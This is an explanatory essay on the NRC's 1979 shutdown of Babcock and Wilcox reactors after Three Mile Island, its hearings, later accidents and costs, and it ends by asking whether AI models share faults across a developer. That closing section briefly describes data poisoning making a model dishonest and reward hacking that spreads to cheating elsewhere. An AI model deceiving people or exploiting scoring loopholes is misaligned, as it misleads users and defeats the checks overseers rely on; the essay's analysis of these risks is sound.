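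The NRC's approach is harder to defend for the integrated control system, which was central to the staff's case against the design, because the agency was relying on operators to work around the system before anyone had listed its faults. Babcock and Wilcox now had to prepare a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace what each failure would do to the rest of the plant. The analysis could have shown how often a single fault would cut off both feedwater supplies. In the order to Arkansas, the NRC recorded that the work was under way "with high priority" and asked for it as soon as practicable.

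The reliability studies also came too late to give the NRC a failure rate for auxiliary feedwater, one of the figures missing in April, before it allowed the plants to restart. The licensees had shown that the pumps delivered enough water, that operators could control the flow, and that alarms would warn them of trouble. These were good reasons to expect fewer failures, but they did not establish how often the system would fail.

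Arkansas Power and Light had to make its remaining feedwater changes during the next shutdown that was long enough, and no later than the next refuelling, so it could avoid a separate shutdown for the work. The NRC later included the feedwater upgrades from the shutdown orders in its post-accident action plan, as item II.K.2.8.

Operator training, at first a condition of restart, became a permanent duty. Arkansas Power and Light promised to keep training and drilling its crews in the new procedures. In 1980 the NRC added heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, the subjects behind the 50-degree rule, to the curriculum for reactor operators across the country. A crew that understood why water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls would be better able to handle an accident it had not practiced.

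In 1982 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this effort in *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities*. The report credited the training and staffing changes of the first two years with making plants safer in the short term, but described them as interim solutions and found that the work had since run into problems and delays.

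## Who decided that a reactor could restart, and could the public contest it?

One official, Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, decided whether a reactor could restart. He released the Oconee reactors 11 days after the first orders and the last two plants on 6 July 1979.

| Reactor | Date shut | Date of order | Restart allowed | Days from order to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
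| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | Unit 3 on 28 April; the others due on 12 and 19 May | 7 May | 18 May | 11 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 | Before the agreement of 27 April | 17 May | 31 May | 14 |
| Rancho Seco | 28 April | 7 May | 27 June | 51 |
| Crystal River 3 | Before the agreement | 16 May | 6 July | 51 |
| Davis-Besse 1 | Before the agreement | 16 May | 6 July | 51 |

Denton released Oconee a day before Duke Power was due to stop its last unit, so the order probably never forced that unit to shut down. The second unit was off for about six days if Duke kept to its timetable. The table understates the delay at Arkansas. After the inspector's discovery on 2 June, the plant had to wait for a second release on 15 June, 29 days after its order.

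### What Denton had to confirm

Under the orders, Denton had to confirm that each licensee had done the required work adequately. The licensee described its work in letters. NRC staff compared the letters with the order, visited the plant to review procedures and question operators, and wrote a safety evaluation. If the evaluation was favourable, Denton signed a letter allowing restart. The commissioners did not vote again, although Peter Bradford had wanted them to.

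For Rancho Seco, the NRC's *Order* (1979) of 21 June also required the staff to explain its conclusions at a public briefing before the plant restarted. Nobody could cite what was said there as evidence before the boards that would later hear the case.

By then the staff had already found the utility's work satisfactory. *Licensee's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Baxter and Travieso-Diaz, 1980), a filing by the utility's lawyers, dates both the staff's written evaluation and Denton's release to 27 June. Outside engineers therefore had no time to study the full written reasons before the reactor could run.

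### How a licensee came to draft the test

The restart conditions came partly from Duke Power. Ellison and Lancher, lawyers for the California Energy Commission, reconstructed the events in *California Energy Commission's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1980). They used testimony from staff at the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, Rancho Seco's licensee.

In late April, NRC staff told the Sacramento utility that its plant should shut down, but proposed no criteria for restarting it. The next day Denton telephoned to say that Duke had volunteered to shut down and had suggested restart criteria, which the staff would accept. The utility feared a shutdown with no stated criteria for restarting, so it adapted Duke's letter to its own plant and sent it on 27 April. The Commission then wrote the promises in the utility's letter into its order.

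This account explains a change in the staff's demands. The staff's status report of 25 April listed what was necessary before restart, including the results of a failure modes and effects analysis of the integrated control system and action based on them. The May orders made that analysis a long-term task, although Denton had told the Senate that the staff gave way only on the timing at Oconee.

Baxter and Travieso-Diaz (1980) write in *Licensee's Reply to the Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* that staff witnesses later testified that they had always regarded the analysis as long-term work. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the status report. Babcock and Wilcox finished the analysis in August 1979, so waiting for it would have kept Rancho Seco shut for at least another month.

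### The request for a hearing

The Sacramento utility was publicly owned and had an elected board of five directors. Two of them, Gary Hursh and Richard Castro, asked the NRC for a hearing on their own utility's reactor. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, made a joint request with the Environmental Council of Sacramento and an association of the utility's ratepayers, arguing that the hearing had to come before restart.

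The Commission granted the hearing on 21 June but refused to hold up the reactor. It set three questions:

1. Were the five short-term actions necessary and sufficient for reasonable assurance that the plant would respond safely to feedwater transients until the long-term work was complete?
2. Should the utility have to complete the long-term work as promptly as practicable?
3. Would that work be sufficient for continued reasonable assurance?

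The parties could also dispute the staff's finding that the utility had completed the short-term actions, but doing so would not stop the plant. The commissioners said that neither the law nor the facts required a hearing first, and that "mere speculation" about what a hearing might uncover was no reason to keep the reactor shut. The agency could act if a problem emerged.

Before a hearing, though, people can only speculate about what it will uncover, so almost no request to delay a restart could succeed on this reasoning. The NRC also required objectors to offer more than doubt to keep the plant closed, although in April its own staff's doubts had been enough to close it without proof that it was dangerous. The Commission could reply that the utility had since done the work meant to settle the staff's doubts, and that the staff had checked it.

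### The court's answer

Friends of the Earth and several individuals asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the 21 June order. In *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. United States of America* (1979), three judges refused in a single paragraph. They read the Commission's two orders, together with the parties' exhibits, as a finding that Rancho Seco could now operate "with reasonable safety". They had to defer to the agency's expert judgment unless it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and they could not find that it was any of these.

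The judges reviewed whether the NRC had acted within the law and left engineering judgments to the agency. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), an article in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, traces this deference to a 1961 Supreme Court decision that let the government approve a reactor's construction before finally determining whether it would be safe. Later courts held that the agency did not have to speculate about dangers that current knowledge could not demonstrate. The article argues that these decisions and the agency's own rules made a finding of "reasonable assurance" practically impossible to rebut.

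The article deals mainly with the licensing of new plants, where the NRC could set aside an objection as "generic" if it applied to a whole class of reactors. At Rancho Seco, the Commission had expressly included a generic problem, the response to feedwater transients, in the hearing, so objectors there had a better opportunity than most to raise such a problem, though they had to wait for the hearing.

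### The hearing in Sacramento

A licensing board, a three-member panel that hears cases for the NRC, admitted both groups of objectors as parties in August 1979. Hursh and Castro withdrew on 6 February 1980, and Friends of the Earth and its partners on 19 February. The hearing opened a week later, eight months after the restart. After two days of statements from the public, the board heard 21 days of sworn testimony between 28 February and 14 May.

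Nobody who had requested the hearing was still a party. The board adopted many of the objectors' issues as its own questions. The California Energy Commission took part as the representative of an interested state, calling witnesses and cross-examining the other witnesses.

The withdrawals led to a dispute over who carried the burden of proof. The board had ruled that the utility must prove its case on every contention once the party raising it had presented some evidence. Ellison and Lancher argued that the utility still carried the burden on all issues. The utility's lawyers replied that the ruling covered only contentions, and that no party was sponsoring the board's questions. The dispute mattered because, if nobody had to prove an issue, the reactor would keep running despite any uncertainty about it.

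The state's lawyers argued that the utility and the NRC had devised the May requirements "virtually overnight", favouring work that could be finished quickly, and that the five short-term actions had not been enough. They thought the board should also consider what the utility had done since restarting and whether the plant was now safe enough. One of the utility's witnesses had testified that, with the same equipment failures and operator errors, Rancho Seco would have had substantially the same accident as Three Mile Island.

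The utility called the charge of haste reckless. Its lawyers pointed out that the state had neither challenged the May order nor asked for the hearing, and that the board had to judge the modifications regardless of anyone's motives for choosing them. They also pointed out that the state criticised the NRC's decisions of April 1979 as hurried, yet relied heavily on the staff's equally hurried status report from the same week. This was a fair point about the report's reliability, but it also weakened the original case for the shutdown.

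NRC staff weakened that case further under questioning. Capra, a staff witness, said that many of the concerns about the integrated control system had been "based on myth and folklore I think a little bit". The staff had suspected the system before reviewing it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had since examined Babcock and Wilcox's failure analysis and found gaps in its scope. But the laboratory judged that the control system rarely failed and prevented many more disturbances than it caused.

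The state wanted a more detailed study. The utility answered that no witness had called the existing analysis inadequate and that the plant's operating record supported it. But its lawyers conceded that the hearing record did not show whether a single control-system fault could still cut off both main and auxiliary feedwater. That possibility had been a main concern about the design, and 21 days of testimony did not resolve it. The lawyers relied on operators to restore the auxiliary supply by hand.

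The staff and the utility also disagreed about when auxiliary feedwater should count as having worked. The staff wanted it to arrive before the steam generators boiled dry, while the utility thought it only had to arrive in time to prevent core damage. As the utility later reminded the NRC, the licensing board left this unresolved. The board considered dryout undesirable but not a great safety concern, because restored feedwater or high-pressure injection would still cool the core.

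### The decision, and a review nobody requested

In May 1981, nearly 23 months after the restart, the licensing board ruled on 29 contentions and other issues. It found the five short-term actions necessary and sufficient, and said that the utility should complete the long-term work as soon as practicable. The board concluded that this work, together with further changes, would provide continued reasonable assurance.

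No party appealed, but the NRC's Appeal Board, which routinely reviewed licensing decisions on important safety questions, examined the case. In October 1981 it tentatively agreed with the result but held the case open for more information. James Fitzgerald, the agency's assistant general counsel, reported this to the commissioners as "a matter of minor significance" in *Review of ALAB-655* (Fitzgerald, 1981).

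The Appeal Board found nothing in the record to show that the utility had installed a safety-grade reactor trip, which it had promised to do by about June 1980. It also criticized the licensing board for relying on seven promised improvements to auxiliary feedwater without establishing how much of the work had been done. The licensing board had praised other measures but ordered none, because it believed it could only recommend that the Commission consider them. The Appeal Board read the Commission's order of 21 June as allowing a board to require further changes itself.

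The state questioned three of the plant's operators under oath and argued that two did not fully understand the plant. The licensing board gave the testimony little weight, partly because people unused to testifying might not give their best answers. The Appeal Board called that reasoning speculation and read the transcripts, each about 80 to 150 pages long. It concluded that the operators knew enough and that some of the questions had been confusing.

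The review also raised a possible side effect of the shutdown orders. High-pressure injection forces cold water through nozzles into hot pipes, which strains the metal. The designers had allowed each nozzle 70 cycles over the plant's 40-year life, made up of 40 injections and low-pressure tests equivalent to another 30. By the spring of 1980, about six years after the plant received its operating licence, one nozzle had been through 31 cycles. At that rate it would reach 70 in about eight more years.

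NRC staff expected the new trip settings to shut the reactor down more often, which would probably mean more injections. The utility's witnesses disagreed. The Appeal Board had no reason to think that 70 cycles were unsafe, but it also found no solid basis for the original allowance of 40 injections. It asked for an analysis of the true limit and of ways to detect damage.

In March 1982 the Sacramento Municipal Utility District shut Rancho Seco to inspect its four nozzles, after cracks had appeared at Crystal River and Oconee. The utility's *Licensee's Comments* (1982), a filing with the Appeal Board, reports that one nozzle was cracked and had lost its thermal sleeve, a liner that shields it from cold water, and that another had signs of sleeve damage. The utility repaired both. By November the Appeal Board had concluded that extra injections were unlikely to make the nozzles less effective,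 but it wanted X-rays of the other two at every refuelling.

The utility offered less frequent checks: at the next refuelling, at the third one after that, and then at every fifth. It argued that the work exposed staff to radiation and delayed other jobs. Even this offer was considerably stricter than the existing rules, which required an inspection only once in ten years. The cracks were first found at other plants, not through the hearing. The cracked nozzle also carried ordinary make-up water continuously, so emergency injections may have had little to do with the damage. But because the Appeal Board had kept the case open, it could press for more inspections.

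Its follow-up on the control system achieved less. In December 1981 the utility reported that it had improved the system's power supplies enough to settle any concern about their reliability. Four years later, a loss of power inside the control system set off an accident at Rancho Seco, according to the NRC.

### Why Three Mile Island Unit 1 had to wait

The NRC treated Unit 1 at Three Mile Island differently, although it was undamaged and had the same basic design as the other reactors. In an order of 2 July 1979, the Commission required a hearing and a further decision of its own before Unit 1 could restart. Rancho Seco was the only other Babcock and Wilcox plant under orders that had a hearing, and it did not have to wait for the hearing before restarting.

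A second order, in August, explained why. Unit 1 had to meet the requirements for the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors, and the "unique circumstances at TMI" raised further concerns. The wrecked reactor next door and the work of decontaminating it might affect Unit 1. The Commission also doubted Met Ed's management and technical resources after the accident and knew of weaknesses in the company's emergency plans and operating procedures.

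These reasons concerned the site and the licensee, so the longer closure did not imply that Unit 1's design was worse. Concerns about the damaged neighbour could apply only to Unit 1, but management competence was relevant at other plants too. On 11 July, two weeks after Rancho Seco's release, the commissioners agreed that the Rancho Seco board could consider management competence.

The Unit 1 hearings lasted far longer than planned. The NRC later recorded that a licensing board had found the plant's emergency feedwater not reliable enough by itself, so safety also depended on being able to cool the core with high-pressure injection. The Rancho Seco board had approved its plant's auxiliary feedwater, but it had also counted on injection as a backup. The two plants had different feedwater systems, so the findings are compatible.

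The Commission voted to allow restart in May 1985, and the reactor restarted that October, six and a half years after the accident at the neighboring reactor.

### Is a hearing after restart a real check?

The objectors had good reason to think that a later hearing would come too late. The first question at Rancho Seco was whether the plant would be safe enough during the long-term work. By the time the board answered it, the reactor had been allowed to run for almost two years under the disputed arrangements. An unfavourable answer could have protected people only from then on.

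A running reactor also creates pressure to let it keep running. In a 1979 licensing case described in the Columbia article, opponents had argued that the money spent on a completed plant would sway the regulator towards approval. The court accepted that this might sometimes happen but would not presume that officials would neglect their duty. That rule is reasonable for judges, who need evidence before they overrule an agency, but it does little for people who believe the pressure is real and cannot prove that it affected a particular decision.

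The Commission's best argument was that it could close a plant at any time, as it had at Arkansas on 2 June without waiting for a hearing. The inquiry at Rancho Seco also exposed weaknesses in the staff's original reasoning and led the Appeal Board to ask about overdue safety work. Questioning under oath is well suited to exposing such problems and can do so while the reactor runs.

Requiring a decision before restart would have kept Rancho Seco shut for another 691 days. If licensees had expected that, they would have had much less reason to agree to a shutdown in April 1979, and the NRC might have hesitated to ask for one on incomplete evidence. Three Mile Island Unit 1 stood idle for years while its restart depended on litigation.

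The NRC could have given outsiders a better chance to contest a restart without waiting for a full hearing. If it had published the staff's evaluation two weeks before Denton signed the release, the objectors and the state's engineers could have pointed out errors while the reactor was still shut. This would have lengthened Rancho Seco's shutdown from 60 days to 74.

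## Did the changes work, and what did the shutdown cost?

The NRC later found that the new pressure settings had greatly reduced relief valve openings and only slightly increased reactor trips. If the settings prevented, for example, nine in ten openings, a valve would stick open about once every 40 reactor-years instead of once every four.

The direct trip had a greater drawback. Hanrahan (1980), in *OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements*, a memorandum from the NRC's policy office to the commissioners, reported that turbine trips now caused substantially more reactor trips than before. The utilities believed that their reactors could safely keep running through several kinds of turbine trip. Hanrahan thought that a reactor trip should be a last line of defence, not a routine way of controlling the plant, and recommended that the NRC re-evaluate both the direct trip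 and the new pressure settings.

The record of the integrated control system is harder to interpret. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewing Babcock and Wilcox's failure analysis for the NRC, attributed only six of 162 reactor trips, just under 4 percent, to malfunctions of the system. In April 1979 the NRC staff had blamed the system for 10 to 15 percent of events. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the staff was concerned with feedwater disturbances and Oak Ridge with reactor trips in general. A count of malfunctions can also leave out faults that reach the system from outside, through its power supply or instruments, and Oak Ridge had criticised the company's analysis for gaps in its scope. A count of trips also does not distinguish harmless trips from those in which a single fault disables several things at once. Three accidents between 1980 and 1985 were of the second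 kind or close to it.

### Crystal River, 26 February 1980

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each plant to have a saturation meter, which shows how far the reactor water is below its boiling point. About two weeks before the accident at Crystal River, a technician there who couldn't see the connector slid a circuit card for the new meter into its rack at a slight angle. This left a pin almost touching a grounded bolt.

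On 26 February, with the reactor near full power, the pin touched the bolt and short-circuited a power supply for the plant's "non-nuclear instrumentation", which measures temperatures, pressures and flows for the operators and the control system. The operators lost about half their normal readings, and a false signal made the control system cut back the feedwater. Hanrahan compared what followed with Three Mile Island.

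| Step | Crystal River, 1980 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trips | 14 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Operators close the block valve | 2½ minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| High-pressure injection starts | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| Operators reduce the injection | Only after the instruments returned | About 4½ minutes |
| Operators restore auxiliary feedwater | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
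| Operators confirm natural circulation | 20 minutes | About a month |

The new training and procedures helped the crew at the two points where the Three Mile Island crew had gone wrong. An alarm from the relief valve's drain tank was enough for them to close the block valve, and they left the injection at full flow until they could confirm, using four saturation meters that still worked, that the water was safely below boiling. Babcock and Wilcox staff in Lynchburg, Virginia, joined over a communication link and tested proposed actions on the company's simulator, and its predictions proved reliable.

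The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the changes, because every operator in the country had spent a year hearing about stuck relief valves, and some of the improvement would probably have come without any order. Auxiliary feedwater also arrived no sooner than at Three Mile Island, and the reactor relied on the injection in the meantime. With the block valve shut and the injection running, the pressure rose until the safety valves opened. Operators cannot isolate these valves, which let out water although their makers had designed them for steam. Hanrahan attributed this partly to the new rules.

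A required safety device had also caused the accident. Hanrahan counted about 80 new requirements since Three Mile Island and judged that they had improved safety overall, but found that the NRC had imposed them too fast for careful engineering. Florida Power could not get enough outside engineering help and missed some deadlines. The policy office had trouble compiling the list of requirements because "no single individual" or organisation knew everything the agency had demanded of these plants. The Crystal River crew had to learn the April 1979 rule on running the main reactor pumps and then its reversal in July, each with its own technical justification. Hanrahan thought such reversals undermined operators' trust in the procedures.

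The weakness in the power supplies was known before the Crystal River accident. In August 1979, after analyzing the control system, Babcock and Wilcox recommended improving the instruments' power supplies, and in November Oconee 3 lost power to its control system. The NRC responded with a bulletin that gave licensees 90 days to report how such a failure would affect their plants. Nine days after the Crystal River accident, the NRC sent *Crystal River 3 Reactor Trip from Approximately 100% Full Power* (1980) to every licensee with an operating Babcock and Wilcox reactor, identifying the failed power supplies as the cause.

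An NRC task force then studied the whole group of plants. *Transient Response of Babcock & Wilcox-Designed Reactors* (NUREG-0667, 1980) recommended dividing the instruments' power supplies into smaller blocks, so that operators would lose fewer readings in a single fault, and acting promptly on the company's analysis and the November bulletin. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on NUREG-0667* (1980) agreed in general but warned that other makers' plants might have the same weakness, noting that many recent plants had not separated the circuits that inform the operators. The committee also complained that the NRC staff increasingly prescribed solutions where the industry might have found better ones.

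### Davis-Besse, 9 June 1985

In June 1985 Davis-Besse, the plant for which the NRC had made a partial exception in 1979, lost all its feedwater.

The reactor was at 90 percent power when one of the two main feedwater pumps failed. The reactor tripped, and then valves closed unnecessarily and cut off the steam that drove the other pump. An operator trying to start auxiliary feedwater pressed the wrong pair of buttons, which blocked its flow to both steam generators. Both auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and shut down automatically. Staff had to go to the pumps and valves and operate them by hand, and the steam generators were essentially dry by the time water reached them again, after about 12 minutes.

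With no feedwater, the pressure kept climbing, and the relief valve opened three times and stuck open on the third. According to *Supplement #4 to Petition for Immediate Action to Relieve Undue Risk* (Weiss and Pollard, 1987), a filing for the Union of Concerned Scientists that drew on the NRC investigators' report, the operator, like the crew at Three Mile Island, relied on a light that showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. The plant had installed equipment since that accident to show the valve's real position, but the operator did not look at it. This time, however, someone closed the block valve as a precaution, and the reactor lost little water.

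The core suffered no damage. The crew had taken about 12 of the 20 minutes that the May 1979 calculations allowed. Under the procedures, they were to cool the core by injection if both steam generators went dry, but the shift supervisor held off because the pumps seemed about to return to service. His decision proved right, but it would have been a bad one if a few more valves had stuck.

The Davis-Besse accident was a clearer failure of the 1979 work on auxiliary feedwater, which had not measured how reliable the pumps were. Both pumps at the plant ran on steam, so one kind of fault could stop both, as happened in the accident. Toledo Edison later added an electric pump. The plant stayed shut for about a year and a half, compared with ten weeks in 1979.

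### Rancho Seco, 26 December 1985

At Rancho Seco, the integrated control system lost power while the reactor was running at 76 percent of full power. The main feedwater pumps slowed, the reactor tripped on high pressure, and several valves that the system controlled moved to about half open. Some let steam out of the steam generators and others let auxiliary feedwater in, so the reactor cooled much too fast. Its water temperature fell 180°F in 24 minutes, faster than in the light-bulb accident at the same plant in 1978. The operators could not close the valves from the control room. Power returned after 26 minutes, when someone noticed that two switches in the control system's cabinets were off and turned them back on.

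The core stayed covered and nothing significant escaped from the site, but the 1979 work had not fixed the cause. In tests before the 1979 restart, the utility had found that the auxiliary feedwater valves moved partly open without a control signal. The remedy was for operators to take over by hand, but in 1985 the crew had too many valves to deal with at once.

Weiss and Pollard traced how the problem had survived, again quoting the NRC's own investigators:

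- **The failure analysis.** The Commission had ordered it in May 1979. The investigators doubted that Babcock and Wilcox's version met the order. It had still identified changes that seemed worth making, and the Sacramento utility concluded that it needed none of them.
- **The November 1979 bulletin.** The utility again saw no need to modify the plant. NRC staff first found its answer inadequate, then narrowed their review and accepted it.
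- **NUREG-0667.** The investigators found no sign that the NRC had ever sent the recommendations to the utility.

The staff had justified each delay by assigning the long-term questions to a general study of control systems, called A-47. When the NRC closed its separate programme on the sensitivity of Babcock and Wilcox reactors, it also passed one of three proposed criteria to A-47 and a related study. But the investigators found that A-47 did not address the questions the staff had assigned to it.

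The study's design helps explain this. *Evaluation of Safety Implications of Control Systems in LWR Nuclear Power Plants* (Szukiewicz, 1988) describes how NRC contractors examined one plant from each of the four makers. They looked for control-system failures that would be worse than the accidents licensees had already analysed, and assumed that such a failure would never disable both sets of a plant's safety equipment. These limits made the work manageable but directed it away from the kind of event that had troubled the staff in 1979, in which an ordinary fault leaves the operators with a lot to do in a few minutes. The NRC handled the Rancho Seco accident separately.

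Rancho Seco remained shut for 27 months. In the NRC's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Rancho Seco Restart* (1988), the agency's chairman, Lando Zech, said the investigation had found significant weaknesses in the plant's condition and management. Cliff Wilcox, president of the utility's elected board, supported the restart. But another director, Ed Smeloff, quoted Wilcox as saying two weeks earlier that the biggest long-term safety hazard was the board itself, because elected members came and went too often to manage something so technical. The reactor restarted that spring.

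### The owners reassess the design

In January 1986 Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, wrote to the group of utilities that owned Babcock and Wilcox reactors. He said that despite the modifications since Three Mile Island, "the number and complexity of events has not decreased as expected", and that the basic requirements for these reactors needed to be re-examined. The owners offered to lead the work and sent the NRC their programme in May. It eventually produced more than 200 recommendations.

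In a March 1986 paper that Weiss and Pollard quote, the NRC staff observed that a fairly mild loss of feedwater activated several safety systems at a Babcock and Wilcox plant but made fewer demands on them at a Westinghouse or Combustion Engineering plant. The 1979 changes had therefore reduced the consequences of the design's sensitivity, but the plants remained sensitive because their steam generators still held little water.

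The NRC published its evaluation of the owners' work, *Safety evaluation report related to Babcock and Wilcox Owners Group Plant Reassessment* (NUREG-1231), in November 1987 and added a supplement in March 1988. The staff called the programme comprehensive and expected it to make reactor trips rarer and simpler. They singled out the recommendation that a plant should go to a known safe state whenever its control system or instruments lost power. Done properly, this would prevent a repeat of the events at Crystal River and Rancho Seco. Nearly nine years after the shutdown orders, the staff also found that every plant's emergency feedwater controls now met safety-grade standards and could work without the integrated control system.

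The staff had substantial reservations about the owners' study. The owners had interviewed operators and maintenance workers without using specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and declined to review the material again. They also had not fully resolved the staff's concerns about the control system. The staff therefore thought future disturbances were more likely to begin in, or be complicated by, the systems the owners had just studied.

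Carlyle Michelson, whose 1978 analysis had anticipated part of the Three Mile Island accident, objected to the scope of the reassessment as a member of the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In the transcript of the committee's *Subcommittee on Babcock & Wilcox Reactor Plants* (1988), he said that Stello had seemed to promise a review of overall safety in his letter, but the owners had looked only at disturbances during operation and omitted earthquakes and other external events. An owners' representative replied that their plants were essentially no different from others in those respects, so a wider review would have had to cover every manufacturer's plants. An NRC staff member said that Stello's office had never complained about the scope.

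In its 1988 letter, *The Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group Safety and Performance Improvement Program*, the full Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the recommendations but warned against drawing new conclusions from them about how the plants would behave in an accident. It also noted that the NRC had added no requirements. The utilities would make the changes voluntarily, and some had been slow to schedule them. The licensees had worked to a list with their reactors shut in 1979, but this time they kept their plants running while they decided which changes to make and when. Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco, however, had each been through a long shutdown of their own.

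### The petition to shut them all again

In February 1987 the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC to suspend the licences of all eight Babcock and Wilcox reactors, including Three Mile Island Unit 1, and the construction permits of two more. It wanted the reactors closed until the NRC had finished the reassessment, held public hearings on the remedies and seen them installed.

Weiss and Pollard argued that the NRC no longer had a basis for letting the reactors run. They said the agency had lost its reasonable assurance of safety in 1979 and regained it only because the licensees made certain changes, and Stello had now written that those changes had not worked as expected. The staff pointed out that neither accident in 1985 had harmed anyone outside the plants. Weiss and Pollard answered that the NRC had closed five reactors in March 1979 over an error in earthquake calculations,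 although no earthquake had happened.

Harold Denton, still director of reactor regulation, replied in March that the concerns did not justify immediate suspension. In a letter to Senator Carl Levin that August, Stello wrote that the owners had more than 170 recommendations in hand, that the plants were safer than a year before, and that the staff found no undue risk in letting them run. The NRC formally rejected the petition in *Director's Decision DD-87-18 under 10CFR2.206* (1987) because, according to its catalogue summary, there was no substantial health and safety issue.

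The petitioners had found a real inconsistency. The staff's doubts were enough to close the reactors in 1979, but its renewed doubts in 1987 were not. The staff replied partly by citing a 10 percent fall in reactor trips over five years, which was weak evidence because both 1985 accidents happened in that period. However, the NRC did know more than it had in 1979. Stello had written about how often things went wrong and how complicated they became, which is different from the chance of core damage. Since 1979, crews had faced a loss of control room instruments, a total loss of feedwater and an uncontrolled cooldown, and had kept the core covered each time. These were only three events, and the Davis-Besse crew had only minutes to spare, but in April 1979 the most recent serious accident had ended with a melted core.

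### What the 1979 shutdown cost

The cost of the shutdown is not well documented. The best available comparison is Surry 1 in Virginia, a reactor of similar size and one of the five the NRC closed over the earthquake calculations. Kaufman, Bodilly and colleagues (1980), in *Unplanned Electric Shutdowns*, put the cost of its replacement fuel at about $10 million to $12 million a month.

The orders and the agreement before them kept the seven Babcock and Wilcox reactors idle for at most about 275 reactor-days, if Duke Power kept to its timetable. Only about 86 of those days were at reactors that had been running when the licensees agreed to stop. The others were already shut, and nobody recorded how soon they would otherwise have restarted. At Surry's rates, 86 reactor-days would have cost around $30 million and 275 around $100 million, in dollars of the time. The true cost could lie outside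 that range, because Surry's owner burned mainly oil and a utility with spare coal plants would have paid less. The estimate excludes the engineering work and the training.

Customers probably paid most of the cost of the shutdown. Virginia's regulators blamed neither Surry's owner nor its customers, and let the company recover the extra fuel cost through gradual rate increases. Pennsylvania's regulators were harder on the owners of Three Mile Island. By May 1980 they had removed both units, including the undamaged Unit 1, from the assets on which the owners could earn a return, although they let the owners charge customers for replacement power. Unit 1 then stood idle for another five years, so its closure probably cost far more than the closures of the other seven reactors combined.

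Rancho Seco's second long shutdown was expensive too. A measure the utility's board put to local voters in 1988 gave the cost of recent modifications as $400 million, but Smeloff told the NRC that the utility's accounts showed only half that.

### Which reactors still run?

Five of the seven reactors are still operating in 2026: Oconee 1, 2 and 3, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, and Davis-Besse. All five have had new steam generators of the same once-through type installed since the 1979 shutdown.

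Sacramento's voters closed Rancho Seco in June 1989, after a year of poor performance. Crystal River shut down in 2009 to replace its steam generators, and the work cracked the concrete of its containment building. The owner gave up on repairs in 2013. Three Mile Island Unit 1, which was not among the seven, closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner has since been preparing to restart it. The NRC did not order any of these closures because of the design's sensitivity.

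### Was an accident averted?

Nobody can know, but some arithmetic narrows the question. In February 1980 three research fellows working for the NRC's advisory committee estimated how often the Three Mile Island sequence should have occurred at these reactors under the old settings. An appendix to a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) sets out their calculation:

**3 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.027 × 0.125 ≈ 0.00015 per reactor-year**

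The terms are, in order:

1. feedwater disturbances in a year;
2. the chance that the relief valve then sticks open;
3. the chance that the plant had not already blocked the valve off, since a telephone survey found that plants did so half the time;
4. the chance that the operators cut the injection;
5. the chance that they fail to close the block valve in time.

The last two terms are the doubtful ones. The fellows assumed that three people in the control room would each have to make the mistake independently, so they cubed 0.3 to get 0.027 and 0.5 to get 0.125. But the crew at Three Mile Island had all learned the same wrong rule. If the crew counts as one person, the terms become 0.3 and 0.5, and the rate rises to about 0.007 per reactor-year, roughly 45 times higher. That is close to Électricité de France's upper estimate.

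| | Lower rate (0.00015) | Higher rate (0.007) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in the 275 reactor-days of the shutdown | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Accidents expected in about 250 reactor-years since | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Chance of no accident in those years | 96 percent | 18 percent |

On either estimate, the weeks the reactors spent shut down almost certainly prevented no accidents by themselves. Any benefit came from the changes, which the shutdown made the licensees complete within weeks and which stayed in place for decades. The 250 reactor-years are a rough figure for all the Babcock and Wilcox plants since 1979, allowing for time spent shut. None of them has melted its core in that time, which is consistent with both estimates. At the lower rate, there would probably have been no second accident even under the old settings and rules, while at the higher rate, the changes probably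 prevented at least one.

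## Do AI models from one developer share faults as the reactors did?

The NRC could halt seven reactors after an accident at another because Babcock and Wilcox had built much the same weaknesses into all of them. If an AI model did serious harm, a regulator might also want to stop related models. The case for doing so would depend on what the models had in common, and a shared developer is weaker evidence of shared faults than a shared manufacturer was for the reactors.

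The AI models discussed here generate text, computer code or actions, using billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train a base model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A model family is a group of models that share a developer and some ancestry, such as base weights, training data or training methods. Brand names such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT are at best a rough guide to these families, because two models with the same brand may have little common ancestry.

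### Four things that models can share

Base weights are the closest equivalent to shared hardware. Developers often make several products from one base model by training copies of it differently or shrinking it. Every copy starts with the base model's faults, but further training may remove a fault from one copy and leave it in another. By contrast, all the once-through steam generators held little water, regardless of who ran them.

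Training data can spread a fault between models with different weights. If two developers train on the same false or malicious documents, both models may learn from them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can pass on those models' faults.

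Developers train AI models partly by trial and error on practice tasks. A program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the scoring has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it and may start to cheat elsewhere too. Any model trained on the same tasks could pick up the habit.

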